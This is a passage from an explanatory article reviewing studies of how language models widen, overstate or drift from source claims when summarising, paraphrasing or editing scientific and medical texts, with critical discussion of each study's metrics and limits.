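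Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a summary. Wierda says ChatGPT shortens text and Voss says models are good at making text shorter, and both could be describing the same output. A faithful shortened copy is a success for a developer who needs a thousand customer emails cut down enough to skim. But Wierda wanted to know what a paper proposed, and a copy that leaves out the proposals is useless for that, however accurate the rest is.

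They also disagree on a factual question: how reliably models find the main point. The evidence is closer to Wierda's view, although it doesn't support "nothing of the kind". The models Liu and colleagues tested wrote fluent summaries, but raters found them less informative than human ones, which is a difference of degree. Voss's rule also covers many tasks besides summarising, such as pulling dates out of a contract, where the user has already decided what matters. Johnson reports that even with Llama 2, specific prompts gave better results than generic ones.

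### Selecting when the reader wanted everything

The opposite error is to leave out content when someone wanted all of it in fewer words. The clinical trial abstracts in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* average 290 words, so a 200-word version has a length ratio of about 0.69, a plausible target for someone asking a model to tighten a text. At that length, GPT-4o's summaries supported 81% of the claims the researchers checked, and Llama 3.1's supported 71%. Another program judged whether each claim was still there, so some of the apparent losses may be its mistakes.

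The prompt asked for summaries, so leaving things out was not a mistake. Abstracts are also dense, and probably no writer could cut one to 0.69 of its length without losing something. But a person who asks for "a shorter version" of a trial abstract may get much the same text, with the same kinds of information kept. A physician would then probably lose some of the statistical results but still get the name of the condition, which she already knew.

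## Research findings that become broader when summarised

When a summary of a trial leaves out who took part, what dose they took or how long they took it, a physician reading it may think the finding applies more broadly than the researchers reported.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models widen findings like this. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 covered 100 full articles on clinical studies.

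They tried three prompts for the abstracts. With the simple prompt, they only asked for a summary. With the systematic prompt, they also told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, which had improved accuracy in earlier research on other tasks. With the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

### Three changes that widen a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of change in how a text states its results.

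**From quantified to generic.** A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category, with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". "Children like sweets", for example, doesn't specify whether some, most or all children do. According to one abstract, disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". ChatGPT-4 wrote that it "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change", which extends a finding about the experiment's participants to people in general.

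Another abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change from past to present tense turns the result of one trial into a general claim about coffee.

**From description to recommendation.** A third abstract said its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 summarised this as advice that communicators "should consider" more formal designs. Researchers sometimes withhold such advice because they don't think their evidence supports it.

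A summary can drop several of a finding's limits in one sentence. One trial found that 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide once a week controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. In LLaMA 3.3's summary, dulaglutide was "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. The summary kept the age group and the disease but left out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

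Other changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are much milder. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek kept the adults with obesity and the comparison, and even began with "The study concluded that", but changed "was" to "is". The published list of overgeneralisations includes this change alongside far more serious ones.

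### What the count measures

Two researchers classed each text as "generalised" if it contained at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding statement of a result, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, classed 100 of them independently and mostly agreed (agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.95 out of 1).

In practice, the classification depends almost entirely on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee tabulate the three changes separately for the four older models. In every column, the number of summaries that went from restricted to generalised equals the number that went from past to present tense. This is probably because generics are defined as present tense and recommendations are usually in the present tense too. The main results therefore show how often a summary puts a finding in the present tense when its source never does.

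This also means that the count misses some changes. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics into 51 summaries, but only 41 summaries went from restricted to generalised. In the remaining cases, the abstract already contained a generalised claim of some kind, so the new generic did not change the classification.

Recommendations had little effect on the results. With the simple prompt, the four older models added recommendations to 19 of their 800 summaries and omitted existing ones from 30.

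### Results by model

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised claim, compared with 88 of the 100 from the other journals. The medical abstracts are the better test because most had no generalised claim to begin with, and they are the only ones that Peters and Chin-Yee gave to the newer models. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries of the medical abstracts contained a generalised claim.

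| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. They calculated these figures by subtracting the 20 generalised abstracts from each model's number of generalised summaries, so DeepSeek's 46 becomes 26 and LLaMA 3.3's 93 becomes 73. In this calculation, summaries that narrowed a claim offset some that widened one, but the newer models seldom narrowed claims.

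None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 2 the numbers are almost identical, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised texts as the human authors did, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5 produced one more generalised summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee list it among the models that did differ, although its p-value of 0.047 missed the stricter threshold of 0.025 they had set to allow for multiple tests. The evidence doesn't support treating ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differently.

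Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company. With the simple prompt, the count rose from 51 to 89 for LLaMA and from 19 to 31 and then 40 for Claude. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 34 to 50 and then 65, but fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5.

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters suggests one reason for the exaggeration. Developers refine their models using people's ratings of the answers, and raters may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. Peters and Chin-Yee see some support for this in ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview and might have had less of this refinement. But that is one model, and they don't know how OpenAI trained it.

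### Odds ratios and the comparison with human experts

Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their comparisons as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the medical abstracts, the odds of containing a generalised claim are 20 to 80, or 0.25. For LLaMA 3.3's summaries with the simple prompt, they are 89 to 11, or about 8.1. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 32, although the share of texts with a generalised claim is only about four and a half times as high (89% against 20%). After adjusting for factors such as the prompt, Peters and Chin-Yee put the ratio at 39. They describe this as a tendency "39 times" as strong, which a reader could easily take to mean that generalised claims are 39 times as common in the summaries.

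They also compared the models' summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write short summaries of medical research for doctors, and which had covered all 100 of the full articles. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised claims. The odds of a summary containing a generalised claim were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If half of the experts' summaries had contained one, this ratio would imply about 83% for the models.

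The figure of 4.85 combines very different results. Four of the six sets of model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, whose odds ratio was about 2 in one set and higher in the others. The odds ratio was about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison didn't include Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding, might generalise more than *Journal Watch* writers do.

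Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised claim by 76%. This figure also refers to odds, so if 60% of summaries contained such a claim at 0.7, about 26% would at 0. A 76% cut in the share itself would leave 14%. Other tests of temperature have given conflicting results.

### Why asking for accuracy may backfire

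The odds of a generalised summary were about 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple prompt (e^0.64, where 0.64 is the coefficient in the statistical model, the logarithm of the odds ratio). The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true effect could be anything from slight to very large.

The effect also varied between models. DeepSeek's generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 50 to 56 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall, although with it DeepSeek's count again rose sharply and LLaMA 3.3's fell.

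Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the cause may resemble "ironic rebound" in people, where trying not to think of something brings it to mind. They say this is untested, and it doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Another possibility is that a model told to avoid inaccuracies focuses on names and numbers, which stay the same when the tense changes. It may also write longer summaries, which are more likely to include a present-tense result. The analysis didn't adjust for length.

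The researchers tried only one wording of the accuracy prompt, "Do not introduce any inaccuracies", so the result may not apply to other requests for accuracy. That wording doesn't mention scope, and a prompt telling the model to keep the population, dose and duration might work better. Rollwage, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have clarified the findings.

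Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would almost certainly improve a model's score on their measure, but it might not help the reader much. "Dulaglutide was effective and safe in young people with type 2 diabetes" is in the past tense but still omits the dose, the placebo and the 26-week timeframe.

### Whether a wider claim is a mistake

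Generic present-tense sentences are normal in scientific English, and many are justified. If a large, careful trial finds that statins reduced heart attacks, it is reasonable to say that statins reduce heart attacks. Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee treated every departure from an abstract's wording as an error, with no way to tell exaggeration from reasonable inference. In his view, abstracts are unusually cautious, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean, which involves some generalising.

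Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalisations can be warranted, and they didn't judge whether any of the ones in their study were. They argue that when someone asks only for a summary, the source text is the standard. Any claim broader than the source is then a fault in the summary, even if the claim is true.

Their reply is convincing for condensations and for any summary that has to be faithful, since "the treatment was safe in this trial" doesn't entail "the treatment is safe". The reader can't tell whether the researchers or the model made the broader claim. But Grawitch is right that the percentages don't show how harmful the changes are, because DeepSeek's "is associated" counts the same as LLaMA 3.3's sentence about dulaglutide.

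A later experiment tested whether such small changes in wording affect readers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) took 18 research conclusions and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge. They asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate how widely each one applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to everyone. On average, respondents rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics, so changing the past tense to a generic does make a finding seem somewhat broader.

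Experts and laypeople also read the same generic differently. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. A scientist may therefore write "statins reduce the risk" expecting colleagues to infer the limits, but lay readers are less likely to do so. Past-tense wording also lowered psychologists' ratings more than laypeople's, so it had less effect on the readers most likely to overgeneralise. Respondents found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generics.

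ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both rated generics as applying more widely than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, while 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, once explaining that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. This fits the idea that developers have trained models to sound helpful and widely applicable. But DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "this study suggests", even though an earlier DeepSeek model had often widened claims in its summaries, so these preferences may not reliably predict how a model summarises.

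### What abstracts have already lost

An abstract may be a poor standard for what a study found, because it is itself a shortened text and its authors may already have removed some of the limits. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, read about 14,000 articles from eight journals. For each article, the model scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions.

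In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the weakest claims on average. The strongest claims were in the conclusions in some journals and in the abstract in others, such as *Healthcare*. The three sections scored about the same in the humanities and social science journals. In most fields, then, even a faithful summary of an abstract would sound more confident than the paper's discussion.

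Thelwall's scores suggest that authors state their main result more cautiously in the discussion than in the abstract. This complicates Grawitch's argument that a summary which generalises beyond the abstract is only following normal scientific practice, because discussion sections routinely do the same. Both could be right, because a claim can be broad but cautiously worded, as when an author speculates about all patients but writes "may" in every sentence. Thelwall didn't check the scores against human readers, because he wanted to know how models interpret the claims. All the journals were published by MDPI, so other publishers' journals might show a different pattern.

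Research on AI itself provides more direct evidence about scope. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts reporting tests of AI turn a finding about a particular model into a claim about AI as a class. It illustrates the risk with an imaginary study in which GPT-4o mini does badly at clinical diagnosis. The study's abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. A model could condense that abstract without changing its meaning and still pass on a claim that the experiment doesn't support.

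### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's full test on the models of 2026. Grawitch tried their three prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation "did not reliably appear". He calls this anecdotal, and one article is too few to show the problem has gone.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with an exact quotation. One of the errors they counted was applying a statement to a wider population than the quotation covers, such as extending advice for people with diabetes to all patients. Each model made this error in only 3 to 12 claims, about 0.7% to 3.6% of those with a valid quotation.

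These rates are far lower than those of 2025, but the tests measure different things. Guidelines are already mostly present-tense recommendations, so two of the three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted had little opportunity to occur. Zhang and colleagues also gave each faulty claim only one label, usually the one for adding something that wasn't in the quotation, and some of those claims may also have been too broad. Still, the result suggests that models rarely widen the population a claim covers when they have to quote the supporting text alongside it.

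Models do much worse when they combine many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. A program extracted each report's main conclusions, then searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and, separately, for evidence limiting or contradicting it. A model judge weighed both sets of evidence and scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed.

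Every system reached 3 or more on at least 22% of its conclusions in each of four sets of questions. In the largest set, the figures were 27% for OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for its GPT Luna 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than its main rival. Human judges had preferred a model that used this method to a rival model, but it scored lower than the rival on a benchmark in the same paper.

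These scores combine scope with certainty, and errors in a report can come from a model ignoring a document as well as rewording it. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The scores therefore don't measure how often the same models would broaden the findings in a single abstract. They give some reason to doubt Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use Claude for summarising science, since both Claude models overstated their evidence more often than OpenAI's models did.

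## Tentative statements that become certain when rewritten

A summary can describe exactly the patients a trial studied and still overstate the result, for example by changing "may have lowered blood pressure" to "lowered blood pressure". Peters and Chin-Yee probably would not have counted this change, because the new wording is in the past tense. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured changes in certainty directly, by looking for lost hedges and stronger verbs, such as "demonstrate" in place of "suggest".

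### Counting the changes

Suppose c(S) is how certain the source sounds, from 0 to 1, and c(O) is how certain the output sounds. The change for one pair of texts is

δ = c(O) − c(S)

Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. With n pairs:

- CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / n
- CD↑ = (number of pairs with δ > 0) / n
- CD↓ = (number of pairs with δ < 0) / n

If a model rewrites ten sentences and three become more certain, two become less certain and five stay the same, CD is 50%, CD↑ is 30% and CD↓ is 20%. Rises outnumber falls by 1.5 to 1. The measure counts changed sentences regardless of the size of the change, so a slight shift counts the same as a change from "may" to "is".

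Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for their hedges and half for sounding certain. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist would, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows the percentage of outputs whose certainty differed from the source.

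| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

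All five models changed the scientific sentences more often than the medical ones. Belem and colleagues suggest that similar scientific claims appeared in the models' training data and the models reuse that familiar wording, whereas an observation about one patient is new to them. They found no sign that models strengthen the claims they agree with.

The prompts may explain as much of the gap. The prompt for paraphrasing science told the models to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", so a model could hardly keep "may be". The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such instruction. The prompt for simplifying X-ray sentences told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing, although simplifying usually replaces more words.

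Every model made tentative statements certain most often when rewriting them as news. One paper said its studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to make amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, but Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered".

Human journalists also make tentative findings sound more certain. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. When they applied their own measure to human-written news sentences about the same findings, 23.9% differed in certainty, in either direction, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the journalists had other sources and weren't told to rewrite a particular sentence. But it suggests that the models change certainty more often than the journalists they were imitating.

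### More rises than falls

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On science, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, Llama 3.3 was the only model to lower certainty more often than it raised it.

Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the most certain quarter to check whether the imbalance arose because tentative sentences have more room to become certain. Every model except Llama 3.3 raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences, but lowered it for only 10% to 35% of the confident ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20% of the confident sentences.

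Larger models did somewhat better at news rewriting. The rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, although it hardly changed on paraphrased X-ray sentences (29.1% and 27.4%). On news, OpenAI's larger models lowered certainty more often than they raised it. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of the sentences but raised it in only 15.1%, so it must have lowered it in 31%. The bias towards certainty that Belem and colleagues describe therefore doesn't extend to every model and task.

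### A possible diagnosis becomes a cause

In one X-ray report, a radiologist noted extra empty space behind the patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition, as one of the possible explanations. Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD.

Both versions contain the same observation and disease name, so a check on names and findings would pass the paraphrase. But the paraphrase states a cause where the original listed several possibilities for a doctor to investigate. Belem and colleagues warn that this could push the doctor towards treating COPD too early. Hedges in these reports affect what doctors do next. According to MIT News, for example, a doctor who reads that pneumonia is "possible" may order a follow-up CT scan.

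In another report, a radiologist wrote that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", which means it seems to be at the upper end of the normal range. A model simplified this to "The heart is a normal size." The patient's version loses both the radiologist's caution and the finding that the heart is nearly too large.

### How the judge compares two texts

Nobody can measure c(S) directly, so Belem and colleagues estimated the direction of the change. They gave both texts to a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, and asked which stated its main finding more confidently. They didn't tell it which text was the original. It wrote out its reasoning, then chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

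The judge then compared the pair again in the opposite order, since models often favour a text because of where it appears. If the two answers agreed on the direction but not the strength, the weaker one counted. If they pointed in opposite directions, the pair counted as a tie.

Older programs score the certainty of each sentence separately, and their scores cluster near the top of the scale. One gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the liver was important in a disease. When the wording changed to "strongly support", the score rose only to 0.999. Comparing the two sentences directly makes the difference much easier to detect.

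To test the judge, the researchers had other models edit scientific findings to make them more certain, less certain or equally certain in different words. On samples of 100 edits of each kind, an early version of the judge identified 99 of the weakened sentences and 91 of the strengthened ones. It did worse on the equally certain sentences, rating 62 as ties with the originals, nine as more certain and four as less certain, and giving inconsistent answers for the other 25.

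Some of the 13 differences may be real, since the researchers often disagreed with each other about such pairs. But if the final judge makes similar mistakes, a model that never changed certainty could score around 13%. In that case, GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% for simplified X-ray sentences might reflect few real changes or none.

### When readers disagree about certainty

Belem and colleagues also compared the judge with people. They had 129 annotators, all with university degrees, compare 20 pairs each from a set of 240. The annotators agreed with one another only weakly, even though each had to choose the majority answer on at least four of five practice pairs to qualify. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

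The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' average. Individual annotators' answers correlated at 0.34, on average, with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a better guide to the typical reader than one person picked at random, but that isn't hard to achieve when people agree so little. Also, the pairs were scientific findings, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judge handles radiology.

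At least one of the judge's medical ratings looks wrong. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite said it was difficult to determine whether there was any. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, though it seems at least as tentative as the original.

If errors like this are random, they add to both the rises and the falls, which inflates the total and pulls the ratio of rises to falls towards 1. Suppose 20 sentences in 100 really became more certain and 10 less certain, and the judge wrongly reported 10 more of each. The total would go from 30% to 50%, and the ratio would drop from 2 to 1.5. The overall rates are therefore probably too high, but the lean towards certainty could be real and even understated. This reasoning fails if the judge's errors lean towards rises, which they might, given the nine rises among 13.

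Counting only the pairs that the judge labelled clearly different avoids some of the problem. When Belem and colleagues did this, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, so most of Gemini's 75% consists of slight shifts. Four of the five models still had 1.4 to 1.8 times as many rises as falls.

The researchers also repeated the main test with one of the older programs, which found changes in certainty in 6% to 13% of the paraphrased X-ray sentences. Nearly all were increases, even for Llama 3.3, the only model that had seemed to lower certainty more often than raise it in radiology. Llama's earlier result may therefore have come from the judge used in the main test rather than from Llama itself.

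Some of the disagreement among people comes from the hedges themselves, which radiologists interpret in widely different ways, according to *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025). Wang, a researcher quoted by MIT News, says that someone who calls an event "likely" isn't necessarily thinking of an exact probability such as 75%. Wang's group therefore represents each phrase as a range of probabilities, some more plausible than others.

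Readers' interpretations of two tentative phrases can overlap so much that neither phrase is clearly stronger. When a model changed "could represent" to "suggestive of", the older program scored the new version as much more certain and the judge scored it as slightly less certain. More annotation would not settle that case. But readers will all agree that "is" is stronger than "may", even if they take "may" to mean anything from 20% to 60%. The measure is most trustworthy when a tentative statement becomes a certain one, which is also the kind of change most likely to mislead someone.

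### Whether shortening is to blame

Belem and colleagues used a statistical model to test whether cutting hedges to save space explained their results. Shorter outputs were more likely to raise certainty (a coefficient of −0.96 for relative length). But news rewriting still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did after they controlled for length and similarity of meaning (a coefficient of 0.74).

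In the news task, among outputs within one word of the original length, about 45% to 55% from several models still sounded more certain than the source. Gemini, for instance, paraphrased "We show that this single meal" as "Our analysis proves that a single meal", and the whole sentence grew by one word. In another case, a model changed a finding "concerning for pneumonia" to one "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia", in a sentence 50% longer than the original.

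So models raise certainty both by deleting hedges and by choosing stronger words, and a request for a shorter text exposes the source to both. None of the single-sentence tasks asked for one. The closest test was on 500 academic abstracts, which the models either paraphrased at about the same length or summarised in one sentence. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and rises outnumbered falls by much more than for single sentences, by about 3 to 1 for GPT and 11 to 1 for Claude. (The published range goes up to 12.3 to 1, for Llama 3.3, but Llama's own percentages imply about 3.5 to 1.)

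If summaries drop hedges to save space, we would expect this stronger shift toward certainty, but the published figures combine summaries with paraphrases. The judge also had to find the matching claim in each text first, and the researchers haven't checked that step against human readers to the same standard.

### Five rewrites in a row

A text may go through several rewrites, for example when someone simplifies a report and then pastes the result into a chatbot to tidy it. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

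Most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but the X-ray sentences kept getting more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one pass and 40% after five, while the share that had become less certain stayed roughly flat for all the models. If each pass had strengthened 20% of the remaining sentences, the total after five would have been 67%, so some sentences are evidently much easier to strengthen than others. Half of the set also had few hedges to lose.

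One sequence began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. In a later version the effusions "may be present", and in a still later one they "are present". Someone checking the first change would probably approve it, because "could" and "may" are nearly equivalent. The second change removed the doubt completely, and from then on the model was working from text that gave no sign anyone had been unsure.

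This probably explains why the drift is mostly towards certainty. A model can delete a hedge at any step, but nothing in its input prompts it to restore one that an earlier step removed. In the X-ray chains, sentences that had become more certain than the original rarely changed back, while those that had become less certain often went on to become more certain. The X-ray reports also used hedging words about three times as often as the scientific sentences (4.84 per 100 words against 1.54), so the models had more hedges to remove. Belem and colleagues consider this consistent with the difference between the two fields but not proof of what caused it.

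In earlier experiments with much longer chains, the text drifted with no such direction. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. When Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back, the tenth version said that a bus was fined $50,000 after a large rock came loose from it. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

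The number stayed the same through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. Every version was equally confident, so measuring certainty would have revealed little wrong with any of them. Mohamed and colleagues instead tested faithfulness by having a model check how many statements in each version the original supported. That score fell about four and a half times as fast for news articles translated through Thai as for those translated through French. When they used two models and four other languages in every round, the original supported only about 5% of the statements after ten rounds.

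Translation isn't the only cause, because the score also fell when the models rephrased English articles 100 times without translating them. These were small models, and Thai was probably scarce in their training data, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about current systems. Five paraphrases by a newer model are a much more realistic test. The damage there is also harder to spot, because "effusions are present" is an ordinary line in an X-ray report, while a reader might well question a bus that sheds a rock.

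### Lowering the temperature

At temperature 0, a model uses greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next word. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, this setting made overgeneralised summaries less common. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty in the scientific sentences by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes increased certainty.

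Lower temperatures preserved accuracy better in the translation chains. Mohamed and colleagues repeatedly translated 30 news articles into French and back at five temperatures. Near 0, the articles lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised, whereas at 1 they kept getting worse. One article reported that UEFA had fined the English and Irish football associations after crowds booed the national anthems. This was still intact after 100 rounds at the lowest temperature, but at 0.75 the anthems themselves had become what was "deemed offensive".

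These results may be compatible. A low temperature makes a model more likely to use its default wording, but not more careful. Suppose a model would paraphrase "may be strongest" as "is strongest" 60% of the time. Greedy decoding would then choose "is" almost every time, so tentative claims would become certain more often. If the model would summarise a trial with "was effective" 60% of the time and "is effective" otherwise, greedy decoding would favour the past tense, and the model would overgeneralise less often. The chains near temperature 0 may have stabilised for the same reason, because a model that always makes the same choices soon starts repeating itself, including any mistakes from the first rounds.

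Nobody has tested this explanation by scoring the same outputs for both tense and certainty. The studies also used different models and tasks, and Belem and colleagues started from a higher temperature than Peters and Chin-Yee did. For now, a developer can't assume that temperature 0 will preserve hedges.

### Asking the model to keep the certainty

For the other remedy, Belem and colleagues added three short instructions to the prompt in turn, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate (make things up), and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

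The third instruction reduced overstatement the most. In the paraphrases, the first two together lowered the share of rises only from 26.7% to 24.6%, while adding the third lowered it to 19.4%, making rises and falls about equally common. This worked better than Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, perhaps because the new instruction specifies what has to stay the same. Mohamed and colleagues also found less drift when their translation prompt prohibited adding, omitting or modifying details.

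The remaining 40% is partly the judge's error and probably partly a result of the task. The models still had to avoid copying phrases from the source, so they had to replace "may" with something that expressed the same amount of doubt. "Might" and "could" are close enough for most readers, but "can" and "is likely to" are not.

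## Meaning changes when models are asked only to edit

Paraphrases can sound more certain than the original even when they are just as long, so shortening can't be the only cause of meaning drift. In two studies, models changed the meaning of texts they hadn't been asked to shorten. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had models revise student essays. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had them make long series of edits to working documents such as accounts and recipes.

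### Essays revised by their authors and by models

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on every draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own. They tried five instructions: general revision, minimal edits, grammar edits, completing the essay and expanding it.

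They measured the change in meaning with sentence embeddings. An embedding program turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together. If e(D1) is the point for the first draft and e(D2) the point for the revision, the edit is an arrow between them:

v = e(D2) − e(D1)

The arrow's length shows how much the text changed, and its direction shows the kind of change. To draw the arrows on paper, the researchers kept only the two directions in which the essays differed most.

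The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer, ran roughly parallel and ended in a part of the space that contained none of the students' essays. GPT-5 mini generally moved the essays furthest and Claude the least. A second embedding program showed a similar pattern.

### What the prompts asked for

Abdulhai and colleagues report that the shifts persisted even when they asked for minimal or grammar-only edits. Their prompts make this less surprising. The "minimal" prompt, printed in an appendix, was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so a model that rewrites every sentence is following the instruction.

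The numbers fit this reading. With the expert's comments included, the "minimal" prompt moved the essays about as far as the prompt to expand them:

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Minimal" | 0.225 | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expansion | 0.199 | 0.354 | 0.383 |

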